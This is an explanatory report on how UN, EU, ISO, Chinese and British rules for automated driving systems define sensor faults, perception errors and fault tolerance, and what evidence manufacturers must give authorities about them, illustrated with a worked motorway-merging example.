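# Safety standards for connected and automated vehicles and the evidence they require on sensor faults

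## What counts as a sensor fault, a perception error and fault tolerance

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the entire task of driving a vehicle, within stated conditions and for as long as the system is on. A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) has an ADS and also exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or roadside equipment. These vehicles steer and brake according to sensor readings, which are sometimes wrong, so regulators and standards bodies want manufacturers to provide evidence of how wrong the readings can get and what the vehicle does when that happens. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Engineers use words such as "fault" and "failure" more narrowly than most people do, so the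 evidence is hard to discuss without defining a few terms.

### The driving task and its limits

In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, the *dynamic driving task* covers all the real-time work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling them. It excludes choosing the destination. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), separates operational functions (emergency reactions and the small corrections that hold a lane and a distance) from tactical ones (perceiving the scene, choosing a speed and deciding when to change lanes or overtake). Merging from a ramp needs both, but the decision to merge is tactical.

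The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as motorways in daylight without snow. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) includes the vehicle's own sensing capability among those conditions. A car can therefore leave its ODD because a sensor has stopped working, even if the road and weather have not changed.

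*Fallback* is the response when the ADS can no longer drive as intended, because something failed or the car has met a situation beyond its abilities. A human takes over, or the system brings the vehicle to a stop. EU law and ISO call the state that a fallback should reach a "minimal risk condition", and the new UN rules call it a "mitigated risk condition". Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle ends up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

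To sell a vehicle type in the EU and many other places, a manufacturer needs permission, called *type approval*, from an authority that has examined the evidence. Much of that evidence now takes the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the drafters of the UN rules preferred safety cases to a single numerical pass mark.

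### From measurements to a list of objects

Sensors measure physical signals, from which software has to work out that there is, for example, a car 36 metres back doing 108 km/h. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) describes what each sensor measures. A camera records the light that falls on its pixels. This is excellent for recognising objects, but with a single camera, software has to infer distance from cues such as apparent size. Lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the round trip takes a time τ, the distance is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also gets speed from the shift in frequency. It works well in poor visibility but is poor at resolving fine angles. A satellite receiver fixes the vehicle's own position. An inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation,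 fills in when satellite reception is lost, but its estimates drift. V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio adds messages in which other vehicles or roadside units report their own position or the objects they have detected.

Software then identifies objects in the measurements and links successive detections into tracks, each with a position, a speed and a margin of uncertainty. It predicts where the tracked objects will go and plans a path among them. The tracks and predictions are often called a world model. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that the planner must treat this model as true because it has no other source to check it against, so even a correct planner can drive into an object that is missing from the model.

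A *perception error* is a difference between the vehicle's representation of a scene and the real scene. Some difference is always present because sensors have finite resolution and processing takes time. Molloy and McDermid use the term "hazardous internal system state" only for a model that differs *significantly* from reality, and judging what is significant requires an actual situation.

### A merge that is nine metres wrong

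For example, an automated car on a ramp is about to join a motorway ahead of another car, which is approaching from behind on the main road at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The other car is 36 metres back, but the automated car's world model puts it 45 metres back. The planner accepts a gap only if the other car would need at least 1.5 seconds to cover it. Covering 45 metres would take exactly 1.5 seconds, so the automated car merges. The real gap is 1.2 seconds, and with the right position the automated car would have waited.

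The same nine-metre error would have changed nothing if the other car had been 200 metres back. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from the chipmaker Intel, therefore argues that a sensing mistake should count as a failure only if it affects the vehicle's ability to drive safely. This seems a sensible way to decide which errors to worry about, but whether an error counts as a failure then depends on the planner as well as the sensor. With a two-second rule, the automated car would have refused the gap at both 36 and 45 metres, and nobody would have noticed the sensing error.

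Now suppose the cause is a defect in the timing circuit of the rear-facing lidar, which adds 60 nanoseconds to every measurement. In its guidelines on ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, ISO (2018) describes a progression from fault to error to failure. The *fault* is the abnormal condition, here the defective circuit. The *error* is the wrong value it produces, a round trip of 300 nanoseconds instead of 240. The *failure* occurs when the component stops doing its job, here when the lidar reports 45 metres.

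A component's failure is a fault for the system that contains it, so the chain repeats one level up. For the driving system, the lidar is the faulty part, the misplaced car in the world model is the error, and merging into too short a gap is the failure. Whether that failure hurts anyone depends on the surroundings, and on an empty motorway it is harmless.

ISO also distinguishes random hardware faults, such as a circuit that breaks down in one car, from systematic faults, which come from design or specification. All software faults are systematic. A systematic fault is present in every car with the same design, so fitting a new part of the same type does not remove it.

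### Broken, not good enough, or attacked

The same nine-metre error can occur when every component works exactly as its makers built it. Suppose the car has a rear camera instead of the lidar, with software that judges distance by apparent size and was trained on cars about 1.85 metres wide. The car on the main road is a narrow city car, 1.48 metres wide. At 36 metres it looks as wide in the image as a 1.85-metre-wide car would at 45, so the software reports 45 metres.

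ISO calls this a *performance insufficiency*, a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a *triggering condition* activates it. The triggering condition here is the narrow car. ISO 26262 explicitly excludes such nominal performance from its scope, and ISO 21448 was written to cover it. The European Commission makes the same distinction in law, where "functional safety" concerns malfunctions and "operational safety" concerns situations in which the system has no fault, including missed detections, fog, rain and low sun.

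In a third version of the merge, an attacker has taken over the radio of the car on the main road and makes it broadcast a position nine metres behind the true one. The automated car has no clear view past the barrier, so it relies on the message. A digital signature would not help, because the message does come from that car. Iqbal and colleagues note that authentication does not guarantee that the content is true. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks.

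All three merges look the same to the driver on the main road, but predicting each one would have required different evidence. Failure rates for lidar circuits can't be used to predict how a camera handles narrow cars, and a million kilometres of uneventful driving are weak evidence of safety against an attacker who picks the time and place.

The boundaries are less clear than the list of standards implies. If the other car sends the same false position because its satellite receiver has broken, the cause is a fault in another vehicle, not an attack. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates them because the remedies differ. Researchers do not always follow the convention. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) includes problems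 related to adverse weather among sensor faults, although most would not be faults under the Commission's definitions. A claim that a vehicle "handles sensor faults" can therefore mean different things.

### What the wrong data look like

Engineers also sort bad data by form, whatever the cause. The last two rows below are, strictly speaking, perception errors, which may or may not be caused by a fault.

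| Form | In the merging example | How easy to detect from inside the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Every lidar distance is nine metres too long | Hard, unless another sensor measures the same distance |
| Drift | The offset grows to nine metres over several weeks | Hard; each day's change disappears in normal noise |
| Frozen value | The other car stays at 45 metres while it is really closing in | Usually easy, since real readings always fluctuate a little |
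| Delay | A position message from a car at 30 m/s arrives 0.3 seconds late | Easy if the time stamps are right, hard if they are not |
| Loss | The lidar sends nothing | Easy |
| Missed object | The other car is absent from the list | Hard; there is no entry to check |
| False object | The list contains a car that does not exist | Moderate; other sensors may fail to confirm it |

A sensor that delivers plausible but wrong readings is a safety problem because it is harder to notice than a dead one. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that a camera or lidar misaligned by one degree shifts an object's apparent position by 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and the downstream software can still report low uncertainty about that wrong position. They similarly call the distance errors of a single camera "silent" because the network can be confident in a wrong estimate.

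Faults are also classified by duration. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, a transient one occurs and goes away, and an intermittent one keeps coming back. Intermittent faults are especially hard to diagnose because a loose connector, for example, may work perfectly in the workshop. Molloy and McDermid report that total failure of a camera is now rather rare, but that manufacturers control intermittent failures and processing errors less well.

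The usual remedy is to compare sensors, but this is known to fail when both are wrong in the same way. The vocabulary part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) gives the example of two temperature sensors and an alarm that goes off when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If something makes both sensors fail in the same way, the difference stays small and the alarm does not go off. In the merging car, comparing the lidar with the camera would normally expose the lidar's nine-metre bias, though with only two sensors it would not show which one was wrong. But if the timing circuit fails when the other vehicle is the narrow city car, both sensors report 45 metres and the comparison does not detect the error.

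Weast regards missed objects as the main danger and detections of objects that aren't there as mostly a matter of comfort, provided that other drivers keep their distance. Molloy and McDermid, however, count braking for a non-existent obstacle as a hazard because it can cause a rear-end collision. The second view looks safer to adopt on a merging ramp, where drivers are often close together and looking over their shoulders.

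### Tolerant of what?

In ISO 26262, a system is fault-tolerant if it can still perform a stated function while one or more *specified* faults are present. In wider use, the term also covers a system that stops performing its function but stays acceptably safe. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that engineers used terms such as "fail-operational" in overlapping and partly contradictory ways, and proposed definitions that separate the cases.

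Suppose the merging car loses its rear lidar altogether. If radar and cameras let it merge as well as before, it is *fail-operational* for that fault. If it can still merge safely but has to go slower and wait for longer gaps, it is *fail-degraded*. If it ends the trip and stops somewhere safe, it is *fail-safe*. If it cannot stay safe, it is *fail-unsafe*.

A vehicle is not fail-safe merely because it stops. Stolte and colleagues observe that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state, because other road users have to cope with the stopped vehicle. One example is a car stopped at the end of a ramp.

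The label also depends on which level of the system it describes. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with two motors, one of which shuts itself off after a fault. That motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply the full required torque alone, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to steer safely.

Most importantly, each label applies to a particular combination of faults, not to the vehicle in general. If F is the set of all distinct faults that can occur, the possible combinations are the subsets of F, so n faults give 2ⁿ combinations and twenty faults give more than a million. Carmakers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which reduces the million to twenty, but the claim then covers only those twenty. A single untreated combination is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. For example,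 the merging car can be fail-operational when its lidar stops working and fail-unsafe when the same lidar overstates distances by nine metres, because the backup takes over only after the car has detected that something is wrong.

So saying that a vehicle tolerates sensor faults means little until someone lists the faults. Even a complete list would leave out the narrow city car, because Stolte and colleagues' definitions presuppose that the specification is adequate and that the technology's limits have been fully considered.

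### The main documents

The UN rules consist of Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation. Under Regulation No. 185, countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale. Among the voluntary standards, Iqbal and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 8800 as extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, and UL 4600 as a standard for arguing the safety of systems that operate without human supervision.

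| Document | What it covers | Issuer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approval of vehicles with an ADS | United Nations | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027; then law where countries apply it |
| UN Global Technical Regulation on ADS | The same subject, as a common basis for national rules | United Nations | Binding only through national law |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Approval of the ADS in fully automated vehicles | European Commission | Law, amended March 2026 |
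| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | ISO | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from systems that work as built but not well enough | ISO | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of machine learning in vehicles | ISO | Voluntary |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on vehicle systems | ISO and SAE International | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles without human supervision | UL | Voluntary |

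## What approval authorities require manufacturers to show about sensor failures

The new UN rules mostly require a manufacturer to explain how its vehicle copes with a failed sensor, whereas an older UN regulation set performance requirements for the sensors themselves. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). An approval authority therefore has to judge the manufacturer's argument for safety.

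### One set of requirements, two treaties

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty. Their technical provisions largely correspond, but the paragraph numbers differ. The UN needed both because countries certify cars differently. Under the 1958 treaty, one country's authority examines a vehicle type, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept its approval. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves the type before sale.

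In June 2026, the 1958 treaty's committee voted to adopt the Regulation, together with 92 amendments that adapt older regulations to automated vehicles, and the 1998 treaty's committee voted to establish the GTR (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless there are too many objections, because the objection period ends then and, according to the United Nations, the regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted. It will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027.

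The GTR is not directly binding on anyone. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each party to the 1998 treaty is expected after the vote to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a party that concludes it cannot do so must notify the forum in writing and explain why. A carmaker selling in Germany will therefore need an authority to accept its evidence on sensor failures, but one selling in Texas won't have to give anyone that evidence under the GTR until the United States writes it into national rules.

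### What the car has to notice

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of No. 185 concerns the detection of "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Guidance put to the drafting group in 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives the three words no distinct meanings, though readers who know ISO's vocabulary might expect them to differ. Under the guidance, they cover any failure in the system's capability to perform the dynamic driving task within its ODD. This includes problems that another system, such as the brakes, reports through a warning signal, faults that give a driver no warning signal, such as a wheel bearing that has begun to wear, and faults within the ADS itself, such as the merging car's defective lidar.

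Because failure is defined as a loss of capability, when the lidar reports 45 metres instead of 36, the authority does not have to determine whether the cause is a broken circuit in one car or an engineering mistake that affects every car. In both cases the system can no longer measure gaps correctly, and the manufacturer has to show that the car would detect the problem.

The narrow city car is harder to classify because the camera that misjudges its distance is working as designed. Under the broad wording, the system should detect this, since it has failed at part of the driving task within its ODD. But nothing in the car is faulty, and the case does not fit easily into any of the three kinds of trouble in the guidance. The narrower reading seems more practical. A car can check whether its lidar is working, but it cannot easily check whether its software has misunderstood an object, because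 software that could detect the mistake would usually have avoided it.

The definition also leaves unclear whether it covers the loss of backup equipment. If the rear lidar fails and the radar takes over without any loss of performance, the car can still do the whole driving task, but it has lost its protection against the next fault. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate proposal on which failures manufacturers must report once cars are on the road mentions loss of redundancy. The same loss should presumably matter at approval too.

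During the drafting, on 10 February 2026, China submitted a guidance proposal specifically on sensor failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists it next to another proposal, dated the same day, on ADS failures in general. The three-part explanation of paragraph 6.1.4.2 that the group took up for its next session has no separate entry for sensors.

That generality is a problem because sensor faults differ so much in how easy they are to detect. A manufacturer can unplug the lidar in front of an assessor and show that the car reacts within a fraction of a second, but this provides almost no evidence about how the car handles a lidar that keeps sending distances nine metres too long. The useful evidence is therefore a list of the faults that the car's self-checks cannot find, with a reason why each is tolerable, although this is much harder to produce than a list of the faults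 they do find.

### What the safety case has to explain

Paragraph 7.3.1.16 of No. 185 and its counterpart in the GTR, paragraph 5.3.1.16, cover the part of the safety case about how the vehicle must respond to a failure it has detected. The drafters were still revising the wording on 10 June 2026, two weeks before the vote. Under that change, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, the manufacturer describes what each feature does when something fails. The feature may go into fallback, rely on duplicate equipment (redundancy) or on equipment of a different kind (diversity), or stop performing some of its automated functions.

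These responses protect against different things, as the merging car shows.

| Response | In the merging car | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A second rear lidar of the same model takes over when the first goes dead | If the timing error is in the design, both lidars are nine metres out |
| Diversity | A rear radar measures the same distance with radio waves | When the two disagree, the car may not know which to believe |
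| Removal of functions | The car goes on driving in its lane but no longer merges by itself | A car already on the ramp still needs a way out |
| Fallback | The car stops somewhere safe, or a human takes over | It may need the failed sensor to reach the safe place |

In Stolte and colleagues' terms, redundancy is meant to make a car fail-operational, removing functions to make it fail-degraded, and falling back to a stop to make it fail-safe. Diversity is also one of the few ways to detect the nine-metre bias.

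The word "or" in the summary suggests that a manufacturer can choose among the responses and does not have to duplicate every component. A slow shuttle that can stop almost anywhere may need little redundancy, but a lorry in the middle lane of a motorway cannot simply stop, so its manufacturer will have trouble arguing that a fallback is enough.

Removing a function requires deciding in advance which equipment each function needs. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed a "Minimum Equipment List" for this purpose, a term that airlines already use. The list specifies which subsystems must be free of faults for each mode of operation. An automated vehicle can have several lists, paired with different operating conditions and abilities, so that it can continue in a reduced mode after a fault or in bad weather.

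For the merging car, the list of components needed to stay in lane might contain the forward camera, the forward radar and the brakes. The list for merging at motorway speed would add the rear lidar and the rear radar. If the rear lidar fails, the car stops merging and plans a route without ramps. An assessor can go through such a list line by line and ask why the car doesn't need the components left off it, which is harder to do with a paragraph about "robust degradation strategies". The list doesn't protect against an undetected sensor bias, because every component on it would still appear healthy and the car would merge.

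### Coming to a stop, with and without someone to take over

The regulation distinguishes two types of ADS feature. ADSF-1 can call on a *fallback user*, a person in the vehicle who must take over when asked. ADSF-2, as in a robotaxi, has a fallback response that never requires such a person, although people may be on board.

Under a correction from SAE, the engineers' association, both sorts of feature must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location, in compliance with traffic rules, when it has left its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the correction. SAE objected in April 2026 to a draft of the guidance that said ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for stopping. Losing a sensor can amount to leaving the ODD, so this requirement can apply to sensor faults.

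A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex to the GTR, and removed the brackets from a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared. "Mitigated risk" is a weaker claim than "minimal risk", which is sensible because a car stopped on a motorway is still in danger.

The deceleration figure allows a rough calculation of how quickly the car has to detect a fault. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on the ramp, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 5 seconds and 50 metres to stop. If it detects the lidar fault with 120 metres of ramp left, it has 70 metres, or 3.5 seconds, to decide whether to stop. If it detects the fault with only 40 metres left, it cannot stop on the ramp without braking harder. It then has to join the main road with one sensor missing, and the safety case has to show that it can do so.

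A person in the driver's seat can do little over such distances, because a common allowance for taking over is ten seconds, in which the car covers 200 metres. In the autumn of 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed a series of amendments on handovers, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The ADS would go directly to a mitigated risk condition if there was too little time for a handover. It would break off the handover and do the same if the user was still not suitably engaged when the time ran out. While a user was taking over, it would reduce its control gradually and could increase it again if the vehicle's response became unsafe. This last proposal creates a problem when a faulty sensor is the reason for the handover, because the ADS may be using wrong information about the road to judge whether the human's driving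 is unsafe.

In September 2026, Britain listed further questions about mitigated risk conditions, including how to define one, how to assess its risk, whether the automated driving feature should be deactivated afterwards, and what obligations remain once the vehicle has stopped. Deactivation matters most for sensor faults, because an intermittent fault often disappears when the system restarts. If a passenger could switch the feature back on after the stop, the self-check might pass and the car might set off with the fault, such as a loose connector, unrepaired.

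Whether or not the rules say so explicitly, the manufacturer has to show that the fallback works while the fault that triggered it is still present. A car in the middle lane, for example, must cross another lane to reach the hard shoulder, which is hard to do safely if it has just lost its view to the side and rear. Showing that a car can pull over when all its sensors work is therefore weak evidence that the fallback will work after a fault.

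### Who judges the argument

The benchmark for the safety case is a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this benchmark is a general concept that favours no particular technology. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it. They may combine several approaches, and the authority should not presume that any one is better.

The benchmark of a competent, careful driver works well for some sensor failures. A driver who loses a mirror notices and will look over a shoulder or decline to merge. The benchmark is less helpful for a nine-metre bias, because human eyesight does not suddenly develop a constant offset. The manufacturer then has to compare overall results, such as whether the car, with its occasional lidar faults, would have fewer collisions than a careful driver with ordinary human faults. That comparison needs failure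 rates and crash statistics, and the choice of data can determine the result.

The assessment procedure also doesn't fully match the requirements. In September 2026 Britain compared the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of No. 185 with the assessment provisions in section 8. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain found some requirements with no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. Britain asked whether section 8 should be kept as it is, aligned, simplified, merged into other sections or dropped. Both provisions on failure are in these sections. If a requirement has no matching assessment provision, one authority can examine it much less thoroughly than another, and under the 1958 treaty every party that applies the regulation must still accept the more lenient authority's approval.

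Another British paper considered approving an ADS separately from the car it goes into, which would spare a supplier from repeating the audit for each model. It listed drawbacks including the difficulty of splitting the requirements, the possibility that companies might withhold information, and unclear legal responsibility. Sensor faults would be a good test of this arrangement. If one company makes the lidar, another the driving software and a third the car, each can show that its own part meets its specification, but nobody may have shown how the car responds when the lidar overstates a distance by nine metres.

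The guidance document should help, but it has no legal force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it provides explanations and examples without introducing new obligations. It presents the regulatory text and an explanation side by side in a table, and covers both failure situations and safety cases. The drafters disagreed about timing, as some countries wanted to finish early and others worried that changing the schedule would disrupt national consultations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the working party reviewed the document in September 2026 and sent it to the vehicle forum for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If that schedule holds, No. 185 will have been in force for about two months before the forum adopts the document's explanation of what "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities"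 means.

The forum also has a workshop where authorities and manufacturers can compare their experience of applying both sets of rules. The workshop first met on 15 October 2026.

### The older approach: sensors with numbers attached

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, but amendments that came into force in January 2023 extended it to 130 km/h and to lane changes.

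The original text requires the car to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, across its own lane and the lanes on either side. Braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² takes about 35 of the 46 metres, which leaves 11 metres, or roughly 0.7 seconds of travel, for the system to detect an obstacle and react.

The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the minimum over the life of the vehicle. The system must detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing back control. It must also check itself continuously. In the regulation's example, the car confirms after starting that it has at least once detected an object at its declared range or beyond. This test is useful because it catches a dirty or weakening sensor that still reports no electrical fault, but it would miss the fault in the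 merging car's lidar, which detects everything but in the wrong place.

Regulation No. 157 also addresses a case close to that of the narrow city car. A single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event, even when nothing in the system has failed, and the manufacturer has to describe the design strategies that prevent this.

After signalling the driver to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car, but it may begin at once if there is a severe failure. During approval, the authority simulates a failure in at least one unit by feeding in false output signals. It does not check several simultaneous failures, such as the lidar and the camera both wrongly reporting 45 metres. This keeps the work manageable, but it means that the official check covers only a tiny share of the possible combinations.

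This approach suits a system that performs one task. The 46-metre figure is based on a particular speed, manoeuvre and direction of view. It is no use for a car on a ramp that must detect traffic behind it travelling at 108 km/h, let alone for a delivery robot or a bus. To regulate every kind of automated vehicle this way, the UN would have needed figures for each manoeuvre, speed and direction.

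### The European Union's version

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles fall between the two approaches. They cover automated parking and vehicles that drive on predefined routes or in predefined areas, so the merging car would qualify only if its makers had specified the route, including the ramp. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026.

The manufacturer has to select three groups of scenarios and show how the vehicle handles them. Nominal scenarios are everyday traffic. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or "operational insufficiencies", and the Commission gives low sun dazzling a camera as one example. In failure scenarios, a component of the automated driving system or the vehicle fails. The vehicle may then continue operating normally if it preserves the minimum level of safety. Otherwise, it goes into emergency operation.

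This is clearer than the UN's single phrase. The faulty lidar is a failure scenario and the narrow city car is arguably a critical one, so both belong in the file. The application form has matching entries, in which the manufacturer describes the sensors and their installation, the design provisions that keep the vehicle safe under fault conditions, the main principles of failure handling, and the fallback strategy. The manufacturer must also state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks.

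"Unreasonable risk" is defined here as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Read literally, this standard is easier to meet than the UN's, since manually driven vehicles include those with tired and careless drivers.

The 2022 text also suggests an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to accumulate that much driving. The manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can demonstrate that the result is free of unreasonable risk, so an authority cannot treat 10⁻⁷ as a simple pass mark.

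The criterion also covers all causes of death together, with no separate allowance for sensor faults. If a manufacturer allotted one per cent of the total to faults in rear sensing, those faults could cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or one per billion hours. The manufacturer chooses this share, which determines how reliable the lidar must be.

### China and Britain

According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry said the country had led the drafting of the GTR's core contents. The ministry also announced a mandatory national standard with more detailed requirements for Level 3 vehicles, which need a fallback user, and Level 4 vehicles, which do not.

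China published the standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. Its rules on stopping are much more concrete than the UN guidance. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aims to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. It switches on its hazard lights and must let the user intervene, and the system stays off until someone restarts the powertrain. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

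The requirement to be able to change lanes implicitly constrains a car's sensors, because a car that must cross to the roadside after a failure needs a view to the side and rear that survives most failures. A manufacturer with a single rear lidar would therefore have to show either that another sensor can compensate for its loss or that the loss is severe enough to justify stopping in the lane. The restart rule is an answer to one of the questions Britain raised about the UN text, but not a very strict one, because a restart can clear an intermittent fault without fixing it.

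China's standard also adds uniform test scenarios to the international combination of simulation, track and road testing, according to a Chinese business newspaper report, *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标* (刘, 2026). The Chinese authorities had little experience of approvals, having conditionally permitted their first two Level 3 models in December 2025.

Britain has put very little technical detail into law, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no requirements for sensors. The Act requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The evidence a manufacturer must provide about a failing lidar therefore depends on those principles and on regulations made under the Act. A company that wants its vehicles authorised must take responsibility for how they drive. The Act also protects the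 person in the driving seat from prosecution for the vehicle's driving, broadly until the time allowed for responding to a takeover request ends. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### Should everyone take the same test?

Before the vote, NHTSA asked the American public whether the draft GTR's requirements were technically feasible and beneficial, and whether they conflicted with US standards. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), the carmakers' group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) filed comments. AAMVA supported the draft's focus on performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements.

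A rule can prescribe equipment, such as a rear lidar on every car. It can prescribe performance, such as detecting a vehicle 46 metres away by any means. Or it can prescribe only an outcome, such as the absence of unreasonable risk, and let the manufacturer argue that its car achieves it. Hardly anyone wants the government to choose the sensors. The harder choice is whether to set fixed performance figures or let manufacturers argue that they have achieved an outcome, and someone who supports "performance-based" rules could favour either.

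Fixed tests cannot cover varied designs, which is the case for having manufacturers argue that their cars achieve a required outcome. A standard test in which the assessor covers the rear lidar is fair for the original merging car, but it is meaningless for a car that relies on cameras and examines the wrong part of a car that gets the other vehicle's position by radio. A regulator could write a test for each design, but manufacturers would have moved on to another design by about the time the test was ready. Japan has already asked the forum to consider how the rules apply to systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Manufacturers also build to the test, so if every assessor imitates the same five faults, they will design for those five rather than for sensor faults in general.

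These are good arguments that no list of tests can be sufficient, but they don't show that tests common to all manufacturers are useless. If approval rests only on a manufacturer's argument that its car achieves the required outcome, the manufacturer chooses which faults to consider, which benchmark to use and what share of the risk to allow for sensors, and then reports that it has met its own targets. An authority needs considerable expertise to notice what the argument leaves out, and the manufacturer will nearly always know more about the car. Two carmakers can also both be approved without anyone being able to tell whose car copes better with a faulty sensor.

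China's combination seems more sensible, at least for sensor failures, and common tests could depend less on a car's design if the regulator specified the false information the car receives instead of the part that fails. Every manufacturer would have to show what its car does when the reported distance to an approaching vehicle is nine metres too long, freezes, arrives 0.3 seconds late or disappears, whether that distance comes from a lidar, a camera or a radio message. The engineers could choose any response, and the assessor could compare the results. For a single AI model that never produces an explicit distance, the assessor would have to falsify the raw sensor data instead, which is more work and harder to standardise.

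The forum still has time to consider changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its working group has asked for authority to draft amendments to both No. 185 and GTR No. 26 and has scheduled the first session of the new phase for December 2026 in The Hague.

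## Evidence from hazard analysis and hardware failure rates

The approval rules mostly leave manufacturers to work out how reliable a rear lidar has to be. They usually do this with ISO 26262, which *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024) describes as the go-to standard for safety-related vehicle electronics. Under this standard, manufacturers identify what the vehicle could do wrong, rate how dangerous that would be, and provide stronger evidence for higher ratings. This works well for circuits that break at random, but software and trained networks do not fail at random.

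### Finding the hazards

Analysts start by listing the system's functions and applying guidewords to each, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "locked". For the function "measure the distance to traffic behind", the resulting faults are a missing distance, one that is too long (the nine-metre error) and one that never changes.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, applied seven guidewords to 24 functions of a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. It identified 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. Those 113 include all seven malfunctions in detecting other vehicles and all six in detecting a failed sensor. The study grouped the results into five hazards and found 1,005 causal factors for them. It cautions that its list of malfunctions is not exhaustive and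 depends on the analyst's judgement. An assessor can check such a list for omissions but can't confirm that it is complete.

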